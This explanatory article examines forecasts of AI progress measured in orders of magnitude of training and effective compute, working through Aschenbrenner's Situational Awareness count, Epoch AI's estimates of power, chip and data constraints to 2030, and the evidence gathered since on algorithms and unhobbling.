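# How much AI improvement remains: estimates in orders of magnitude, and what counts as evidence that progress will continue

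## What does it mean to count AI progress in orders of magnitude?

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants by running text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. Thousands of specialised chips repeatedly correct those numbers until the network predicts the data well, which takes a very large amount of computation. For over a decade, developers who used more computation for training have generally got more capable systems, and the amount they use has grown several-fold each year. Forecasters therefore often express AI's prospects as a number of tenfold increases, or orders of magnitude (OOMs), in computation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised "counting the OOMs" in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness*.

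Forecasters disagree about how many tenfold increases remain and about what would show that further increases no longer bring worthwhile improvements. The second question comes up whenever a prominent model disappoints, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 disappointed many observers in 2025.

### Factors of ten

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity that grows a hundredfold has grown by two orders of magnitude. In general, growth by a factor of g is log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, and a tripling is 0.48, which most forecasters round to a half.

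Orders of magnitude simplify calculations of repeated growth because you add them instead of multiplying growth factors. A quantity that triples every year is 81 times as large after four years (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Each tripling is about 0.48 orders of magnitude, so the total is 4 × 0.48, or about 1.9.

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
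| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 16x (1.2 OOMs) |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81x (1.9 OOMs) |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | 256x (2.4 OOMs) |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625x (2.8 OOMs) |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10,000x (4 OOMs) |

The fivefold row matters most in practice. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that the cost of training is rising 3.5x a year and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys is rising 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x. In orders of magnitude, they are 0.54 and 0.17, which add up to 0.71. The chip figure starts only in 2023, so the close match with the measured 0.7 is partly luck. Still, the sum shows more clearly than the product that roughly three quarters of each year's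 growth in orders of magnitude comes from spending more money, and a quarter from better value in chips.

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so growth by a steady percentage looks like a straight line. This makes steady growth easy to see, but it can hide how much each step adds. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations takes 9 × 10²⁵ extra operations. The next step looks just as long on the chart but takes ten times as many extra operations, along with the chips and electricity to run them.

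### What goes into a training run

The basic unit of computation here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same in print, is the speed of a chip.)

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the numerical precision Meta used, so in 72 days (6.2 million seconds) the chips could have performed at most about 10²⁶ FLOP. They actually performed about 4 × 10²⁵, or some 40% of that maximum. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 12.5 times as much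 as Llama 3.1 405B, or 1.1 orders of magnitude more.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

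Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. People may judge which answers are good, though in mathematics and programming software can often check them instead.

Post-training used to take a small share of compute, and many older counts ignore it. Leaving it out is getting harder to justify. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) cites reports that developers could soon use as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, but developers publish so little about post-training that outsiders can't establish a reliable growth trend for it.

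Training compute also leaves out two large uses of chips: experiments, the many smaller runs in which researchers try out ideas, and inference, the computation done whenever someone uses the finished model. Inference has become more important since late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate steps before answering. A model can therefore get better results by using more computation when it answers, with no change in its training compute.

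### Effective compute

Counting only the operations used in training would miss improvements in method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Forecasters include such improvements by converting them into compute. If a new method reaches the old result with a tenth of the operations, it has a compute multiplier of 10. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the multipliers accumulated since some reference year.

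Suppose a reference model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its successor takes 10²⁶, 100 times as much, and uses a method that is ten times as efficient. Training an equally good model with the old method would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore grown 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude, with two from the larger run and one from the better method. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses "physical FLOP" for the compute actually used and "effective FLOP" for the amount the old method would have needed.

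Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write effective compute as A × C, where C is training compute and A is the accumulated multiplier from more efficient methods. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of A and C. If compute grows fivefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same figure for an ordinary year of AI progress.

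*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a higher figure for annual growth. It estimates that effective compute from pre-training grows more than tenfold a year, then multiplies by 3 for improvements in post-training, for a total of more than 30-fold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The difference between 15-fold and 30-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of 32 over five years. Much of that difference comes from the factor of 3, an informal estimate from Anthropic. Epoch AI points out in a newsletter post on software progress that the company gave no reasoning for it. Two counts in "OOMs of effective compute" are therefore comparable only if they include the same factors.

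A deeper problem with the unit is that a multiplier may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) defines it more carefully, as a function f(C) such that a new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old method with compute C. If f has the same value at every size of run, "ten times better" is a complete description. But f may rise with C. A method could save little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one. A developer could then get a larger software gain just by building a bigger run, without any new invention, so hardware and software gains can no longer be counted separately.

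Distillation poses a different problem for measuring effective compute. Developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model performs remarkably well for the compute used to train it. By the usual definition, distillation therefore provides a large compute multiplier. But Epoch AI observes that a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to exceed that model's abilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, whereas effective compute is supposed to represent a larger budget for reaching new ones.

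Gains can also be multiplied only if they apply to the same thing. A tenfold efficiency gain in training models to write code, followed by a tenfold gain in training them to read X-rays, does not produce a hundredfold gain in either. Even when gains do combine, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that compute and methods complement each other, so the value of increasing both together is a poor guide to what many orders of magnitude of one alone would bring. Six orders of magnitude from software, with chips held fixed, might have quite different effects from six achieved through the field's usual mix of the two.

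The unit is still a reasonable summary of progress over a few years if both inputs keep growing as they have been. It becomes less reliable the further a forecast goes beyond the conditions in which the multipliers were measured.

### What "remaining improvement" can mean

Estimates of how much AI improvement remains range from two orders of magnitude to more than thirty. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions being asked, rather than differences in optimism.

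Some estimates extend current trends to a certain date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that developers could train the largest models of 2030 with roughly 3,000 times the compute of today's, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, if compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a figure of 1,000 times, or three orders of magnitude. The two figures imply similar growth rates, since five years at 4x a year gives 1,024 times and five years at 5x gives 3,125 times. Epoch AI put the historical rate at 4x to 5x.

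Others estimate how large a training run the available resources would allow. In 2024 Epoch AI examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Whether anyone attempts one depends on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch did not assess. The number of orders of magnitude remaining also depends on the starting point. Such a run would use four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 2.6 more than Grok 4, a later and larger run.

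The answers to the two questions can differ widely, even within one document. Besides its 3,000-fold trend, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 before shortages of power, chips or data limit further growth. That is 2.1 orders of magnitude, and 1/24 of the trend figure.

Leaving aside human constraints such as regulation, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of possible gain from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from making more chips with energy captured on Earth. Orders of magnitude add, so the total is 23, or 32 if chips could use all the energy the Sun emits. The paper describes itself as a rough research note. Its figures measure effective compute rather than training compute and have no dates attached, so they should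 not be read as a more optimistic forecast than the 3.5 above. They provide almost no evidence about progress in the next five years.

### The two inferences in every forecast

However a forecaster counts, predicting future AI from past growth takes two inferences. The first is that the inputs will keep growing, and the second is that this growth will keep making AI more capable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* follows this division, with one half on scale and the other on capabilities.

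The argument for the first inference is mainly that growth has been steady for a long time and that its causes persist. Exponential growth arises when a quantity grows in proportion to its present size, as investments often do when people reinvest the returns. This pattern need not continue, and Whitfill and colleagues doubt that it will hold through 2030. They have good evidence in OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, from which they derive growth near the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards.

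The second inference requires a function that converts effective compute into a measure of what the model can do, which the definition of effective compute doesn't supply. Whitfill and colleagues use a measure called the time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled human) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They find that it rose in a regular way with compute between 2019 and 2025, but say they cannot guarantee that the relationship will hold afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded. It describes continued growth in the inputs as technically feasible until about 2030, but notes substantial uncertainty about how that investment will translate into capability.

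Much of the talk about AI "hitting a wall" comes from confusing the two inferences. Epoch AI separates several claims that go by this name. One is that the formulas linking training compute to a model's prediction error might break down. Another is that the formulas might hold while performance on useful tasks falls short of what researchers expected. Both would be failures of the second inference. People also say "wall" to mean that the next increase in compute is harder to pay for, power and supply with data, which concerns only the first inference. In 2025 Epoch AI found little public evidence that the formulas were failing. It found the argument about rising difficulty compelling, but not strong enough to predict a halt before 2030.

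The inferences depend on one another, which makes them harder to test one at a time. Investors pay for larger runs because they expect the resulting models to earn money, so if more compute failed to produce useful capability, the growth of compute would soon slow too. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth also slows software progress, because researchers need compute for the experiments through which they discover better methods. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result depends on their stated but contestable assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the supply of human or artificial researchers, limits the discovery of better methods.

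## How did the best-known count reach a 100,000-fold increase?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his count in June 2024, fifteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4. No model much stronger than GPT-4 had come out since, and some commentators were saying that AI progress had stalled. Situational Awareness responds by adding up the growth in inputs from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and projecting it to the end of 2027. This gives "another ~100,000x effective compute scaleup", or five orders of magnitude.

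The 100,000-fold total combines growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Aschenbrenner also lists a third source of improvement, which he calls "unhobbling", but leaves it out of the total. It covers changes such as tools and step-by-step reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner took his compute figures from Epoch AI. The one for GPT-4 is a range because outsiders had to estimate it.

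| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 75x (1.9 OOMs) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 27x to 133x (1.4 to 2.1 OOMs) |

This makes an increase of 2,000x to 10,000x from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner gives 3,000x to 10,000x (about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude). Nearly half of those orders of magnitude came in a single year, when OpenAI went from running a small experiment to using a whole data centre. No developer can repeat that jump. GPT-4 already needed a new and much larger cluster of chips.

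He started his estimate for algorithms from a trend of half an order of magnitude a year, which would give two orders of magnitude over four years. He then lowered it because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI has stated that it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two of the four years brought new methods into the models. That leaves one order of magnitude, which he regards as a conservative lower bound. His total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude is the sum of 1 to 2 from algorithms and 3.5 to 4 from compute.

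### The projection to 2027

Situational Awareness calls two more orders of magnitude of compute after GPT-4 "very likely" by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner considers three plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more, and mentions a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a cluster of that size. He estimates that better algorithms would add another one to three orders of magnitude, with a best guess of two. He puts the total at 3 to 6, "with perhaps a best guess of ~5".

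| Assumption | Compute | Algorithms | Total OOMs | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1,000x |
| "Very likely" compute, best guess for algorithms | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10,000x |
| "Plausible" compute, best guess for algorithms | 3 | 2 | 5 | 100,000x |
| High end of both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1,000,000x |

Aschenbrenner's range is right, but his best guess of five orders of magnitude, or 100,000x, is on the high side. His yearly rates are half an order of magnitude for compute and half for algorithms, which add up to four orders of magnitude over four years, or 10,000x. Reaching five requires either a third order of magnitude from compute or a gain from algorithms at the top of his range. The midpoints of his two ranges, 2.5 for compute and 2 for algorithms, add up to 4.5, or about 30,000x.

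Aschenbrenner was probably rounding up to five orders of magnitude. The best defense of the figure is that GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027, so one order of magnitude a year does come close to five. But he multiplies by four when he derives his two orders of magnitude from algorithms, so this can't be quite how he got there. To illustrate the headline figure, he imagines that training GPT-4 took three months and concludes that in 2027 a leading developer could train an equally good model in a minute. With four orders of magnitude it would take about 13 minutes, which is almost as startling. The discrepancy matters mainly to someone who wants to score the forecast later, since a developer could fall a factor of ten short of the headline figure and still be on his trend.

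Aschenbrenner didn't expect the pace to last. In an addendum to the essay, he estimates the decade's total at over ten orders of magnitude and predicts a "slow slog" from the early 2030s. By then, spending on a single cluster would be near the limit of what the economy can support, chips would already be fully specialised for AI, and most available scientific talent would be working in the field. He infers that uncertainty about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives should be spread over orders of magnitude instead of years. If AGI lies somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude, it will most probably arrive in the years when developers are moving through them fastest.

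### The evidence on algorithms, and the trouble with prices

The compute part of the count is based on fairly direct estimates, but the algorithmic part is harder to support because the leading developers had largely stopped publishing their methods.

Aschenbrenner's best data come from ImageNet, a long-running test of how well programs identify what is in a photograph. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed to train a model to a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year. This is the relevant quantity, but it was measured on image models rather than language models. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars, and some individual improvements. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, improved efficiency by at least 3x. Google claimed that Gemini 1.5 Pro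 outperformed Gemini 1.0 Ultra with "significantly less" training compute.

Aschenbrenner also argues from prices. GPT-4 cost $30 to $60 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at its release, about the same as GPT-3's $60 at its release. Under the Chinchilla laws, the best size for a model grows with the square root of effective compute, and the cost of running a model grows roughly with its size. If effective compute rose 10,000-fold between the two models, GPT-4 should have been 100 times as large and 100 times as expensive to run. Since the price hardly changed, better methods must have offset that 100-fold increase, which is two of the four orders of magnitude. He calls the calculation naive.

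He writes that the cost of solving about half the problems in MATH, a set from high-school mathematics competitions, fell by nearly 1,000x in under two years. A footnote gives his calculation. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% by answering every problem 64 times and choosing the most common answer. GPT-4 reached a similar score in early 2023 at what he estimates was a twentieth of the cost. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 54.9% at a price per token 57 to 85 times lower than GPT-4's. He counted this as only a 30-fold reduction in case Gemini wrote longer answers. Together, the two reductions come to 600-fold, or 2.8 orders of magnitude.

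These are costs of using a model, but the count should be based on the cost of training one. One can fall while the other rises. Much of the saving between Minerva and GPT-4 came from no longer answering each question 64 times, and GPT-4 may not have needed the repetition because OpenAI used more compute to train it. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla laws, which wastes training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. Newer chips, better software for running models and thinner profit margins also lower prices without making training more efficient in the sense relevant to the count.

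Aschenbrenner concedes that he is measuring inference. He argues that many improvements help with both inference and training, for instance when a better method gets the same performance out of a smaller model. That's fair, and it makes large gains in training efficiency believable, but it doesn't show how fast training efficiency is improving. The price trend has held up very well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. But this trend adds little support for Aschenbrenner's estimate of two orders of magnitude from training algorithms.

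### Why unhobbling stays outside the total

Aschenbrenner compares a language model, by default, to a person who must answer a hard mathematics question with the first thing that comes to mind. The same model gives better answers when it can work through the steps in writing. He groups this change with reinforcement learning from human feedback, access to tools, longer inputs, and "scaffolding", software that has a model plan a task, attempt it and criticise the result in separate stages.

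He cites some very large gains. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. On mathematics and reasoning problems, having a model write out its steps can improve results as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better post-training and scaffolding raised the figure to nearly 40%.

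Each of these multipliers applies to a particular kind of task, so there is no single number for unhobbling to add to the sum. Situational Awareness says these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others, and guesses that they are roughly similar in size.

Aschenbrenner tries one conversion, from computation used in answering to computation used in training. A 2021 study of the board game Hex found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training. He supposes that language models might learn to use millions of tokens of thought on a problem instead of hundreds, an increase of four orders of magnitude. At 100 tokens a minute, this is the difference between a few minutes of human thinking and several months. If the ratio from Hex carried over, the increase would be worth about three orders of magnitude of pre-training. The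 ratio may not carry over, and it could only apply to problems where longer thinking helps.

Critics have challenged the unhobbling category. If step-by-step reasoning and human feedback are improvements in algorithms, the essay's estimate of algorithmic progress may already include them, in which case it counts them twice. If they are something else, nobody can express them in compute, and "OOMs" becomes a loose term for growth in compute, methods and ability. Critics also complain that unhobbling makes Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-school student almost impossible to refute, because he can attribute any failure to hobbling rather than a lack of intelligence.

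Double-counting affects his evidence more than his total. The ImageNet and language-modelling trends measure how well networks recognise or predict data after training, without tools or step-by-step reasoning. The MATH comparisons use post-trained models that write out their reasoning, so the 600-fold or 1,000-fold fall in cost includes gains from both lines of his count. The objection doesn't apply to the estimate of half an order of magnitude a year if it rests only on the older ImageNet and language-modelling trends.

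As for the missing unit, the critics are right that there isn't one, but the five orders of magnitude don't depend on it. They do depend on being able to tell a better base model from a better-used one. Recent data suggest that this is possible. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that a model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of his post, lists losses next to scores on a capability index called AECI:

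| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. So most of the gain in o1 and o3 must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training, and that gain was larger than the one GPT-4.5 got from a better base model. This is good evidence for treating unhobbling as a separate category, about as important as the others. But index points still don't convert into FLOP, and the complaint about the high-school student stands, because measuring loss can't establish how clever a fully unhobbled GPT-4 would have been.

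### How the inputs have fared

The compute used to train the largest models has grown almost exactly as Aschenbrenner projected. According to Our World in Data, a website that publishes research data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026 has the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training compute has grown 47-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, in three and a half years. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year would have given 1.75. If the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020 continues, the total increase since GPT-4 will be about 2.6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. That is between the two orders of magnitude he thought very likely and the three he thought plausible.

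The match is less precise than it looks. These estimates come from Epoch AI, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives their margins of error as a factor of 3 in either direction for those labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A factor of 3 is a year's growth on Aschenbrenner's trend. The estimates also include post-training, which takes a larger share of compute than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote, so some of Astra's 47-fold increase may belong on his third line.

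Other developers have been further from the trend. In mid-2025, public estimates put xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an order of magnitude above it and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to a half below. Anthropic seems to have stayed below. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That is at most five times GPT-4's compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude above it, while the trend rose from 1.4 to 1.9 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 during the year. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the discussion, notes that the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

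This disclosure is probably the best public evidence about Aschenbrenner's other two lines. Some of the models it covers advanced the frontier of capability. If Anthropic can do that with at most five times GPT-4's compute, better methods must account for most of the improvement over GPT-4. It is unclear how much of it came from more efficient pre-training and how much from unhobbling. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that methods which became available in 2026 made pre-training about three times as efficient. That is half an order of magnitude, the gain Aschenbrenner expected each year. Estimates of software progress are still very uncertain, so it is hard to tell whether algorithms have delivered the 1.9 orders of magnitude since GPT-4 that Aschenbrenner's rate implies.

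Aschenbrenner was also right about the direction unhobbling would take. He wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, notice errors and think at length, and OpenAI released o1 three months later. More people shared his expectation that electricity would become a constraint, but his conclusion that only natural gas could power the largest American clusters was unpopular. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post from May 2026, notes that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion site, despite the large cloud companies' climate pledges.

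### The forecast about AI researchers

The essay's best-known prediction is that AI could be doing the jobs of AI researchers and engineers by 2027, which Aschenbrenner calls "strikingly plausible". That prediction could be wrong even if every input to Aschenbrenner's count is right. A developer could also build such a system with less effective compute than he projected.

To get from the inputs to the researcher, he compares models to stages of schooling. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert with a PhD. This assumes that equal numbers of orders of magnitude bring equal jumps in ability, and that school years are a sensible scale for ability.

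Critics object mainly to the scale. A preschooler can become a researcher over twenty years because of the ability to learn, which includes noticing what you don't know and deciding what to study next. GPT-2, at the bottom of the scale, had no such ability. Since the scale ignores this ability at the bottom, it gives no reason to expect it at the top, although an automated researcher would certainly need it.

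Aschenbrenner partly answers this objection by pointing out that models can learn from material in their prompt. Given a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into it about as well as a person using the same materials. But he concedes in a footnote that there was no good way to make such learning permanent, as people do when they practise. He hoped that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data would fill the gap. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on whether these methods can do so, and we can't learn that by counting orders of magnitude.

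The deadline is still a year away, and the evidence so far is mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems had begun to automate more of their own development. The company now proposes to publish how much of its research and development AI performs. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its capability index. Epoch AI's staff study the AI industry and don't train frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about AI engineering. It is stronger evidence against Aschenbrenner's broader prediction of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that a company could hire like an employee and leave to complete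 large projects alone.

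## How much further can training compute grow?

A training run's compute is a product, and a forecast of it is a set of guesses about how far each factor can grow:

training compute = spending on chips × speed per dollar × share of the chips in the run × utilisation × length of the run

Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and is as fast as 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It can therefore perform about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁰ for each dollar it cost. Utilisation, the share of top speed that a run achieves in practice, was about 40% for Llama 3.1 405B. If every chip at New Carlisle worked on one run for 60 days at 40% utilisation, the run would use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1.9 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 used.

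Speed per dollar depends partly on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Switching to 8 bits would double the compute of the New Carlisle run to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the same chips.

Spending and chip quality can keep growing for a long time, but the other factors will soon reach their limits. Neither the share of chips used for training nor their utilisation can exceed 100%. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would add 0.4 orders of magnitude, once. Halving the number of bits used for each number adds at most 0.3, and developers can do this only a few times before the numbers become too coarse to train with. Runs can get longer only until runs started later, with newer chips and methods, would overtake them. If training compute is growing faster than spending and chip quality can explain, part of the growth comes from gains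 that can't be repeated indefinitely.

### The 2024 estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

When Epoch AI studied the limits on training compute in August 2024, the largest runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and were growing fourfold a year. Epoch's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP extends that trend for six more years, and most of its work went into checking whether anything would prevent that growth.

For power, the starting point was Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large, but it wouldn't need 5,000 times the power:

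| Source of growth, 2024 to 2030 | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More electric power | 200x | 2.3 |
| More operations per watt from better chips | 4x | 0.6 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2x | 0.3 |
| Longer runs | 3x | 0.5 |
| Total | about 5,000x | 3.7 |

The run would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), compared with the average of about 20 GW that all data centres in the United States were drawing. Epoch AI expected a single site to have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites. It projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW, with 30 GW for AI and 60 GW for other uses. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of that into one run, which comes to 8 GW. This estimate has a wide range, 2 to 45 GW, partly because AI's share is the difference between two uncertain totals.

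Building power stations is cheap compared with buying the chips, but the infrastructure they need takes years. New transmission lines take about ten years, the wait to connect a power plant to the American grid averages five, and transformers can take two years to arrive.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Nvidia expected to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024. The main obstacles to making more were the production of high-bandwidth memory and "packaging", which joins the memory to the processor. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since 2 million H100s would take up only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Epoch AI thought chip production could grow 30% to 100% a year, enough for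 a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in its central projection.

Delays limit the size of a training run, and buying more chips does not remove that limit. A developer trains a network on one batch of data after another, and each batch has to pass through the network's layers in order. A model with 700 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), trained on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens in batches of 60 million tokens, would need about 230 million batches. Finishing in nine months would leave a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 840 layers at 120 microseconds each. Epoch AI calculated that this is about the largest model that could be trained in that time, and that training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers could slow each layer to 400 microseconds, which would lower the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still 35 times the size of the run in question.

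| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2.7 to 4.2 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.7 to 5.4 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 to 7.0 |
| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 5.2 to 6.7 |

A training run has to stay within all of these limits at once, so the lowest one determines how large it can be. The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range for power across several sites. "Feasible" therefore means roughly a central guess about how much power the grid could supply, and a limit ten times lower would not have been very surprising.

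### Run length and electric power

The 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put the largest training run of 2030 at about 10²⁹ FLOP and its power demand at about 10 GW. The earlier estimate was for twice as much compute but only 6 GW, and the length of the run probably explains most of the difference. The earlier estimate allowed for runs of about seven months, three times as long as Llama's 72 days, but by 2025, reports suggested that frontier runs had settled at around two months. Without the threefold increase in length, the earlier run would need 18 GW, and a run half as large would need 9 GW.

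Developers have a good reason not to train for longer. Suppose a run must finish on a certain date, and that chips, budgets and methods together improve by a factor of g each year. Starting T years before the deadline gives the run more time but commits it to chips, budgets and methods that are together worse by a factor of gᵀ. The result is proportional to T × g⁻ᵀ, which is greatest when T = 1/ln(g), so faster progress makes the best length shorter. For tenfold yearly improvement, the best length is 0.43 years, or about five months.

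Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that third, growth will fall from 5x a year to about 3x. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, which would take more power.

So far, power has been less of an obstacle than the 2024 analysis suggested. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide demand in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If "tens" means at least 20 GW, American AI data centres were already drawing about 14 GW, nearly half of what the 2024 analysis projected for 2030. The New Carlisle site, at 1.1 GW, is already within that analysis's range for a single site in 2030. The computing power of the fastest single data centre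 has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI.

A 10 GW training run is still a long way off. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW across all its data centres at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. A 10 GW run would use most of that, leaving little for experiments or users.

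### Chip production since 2024

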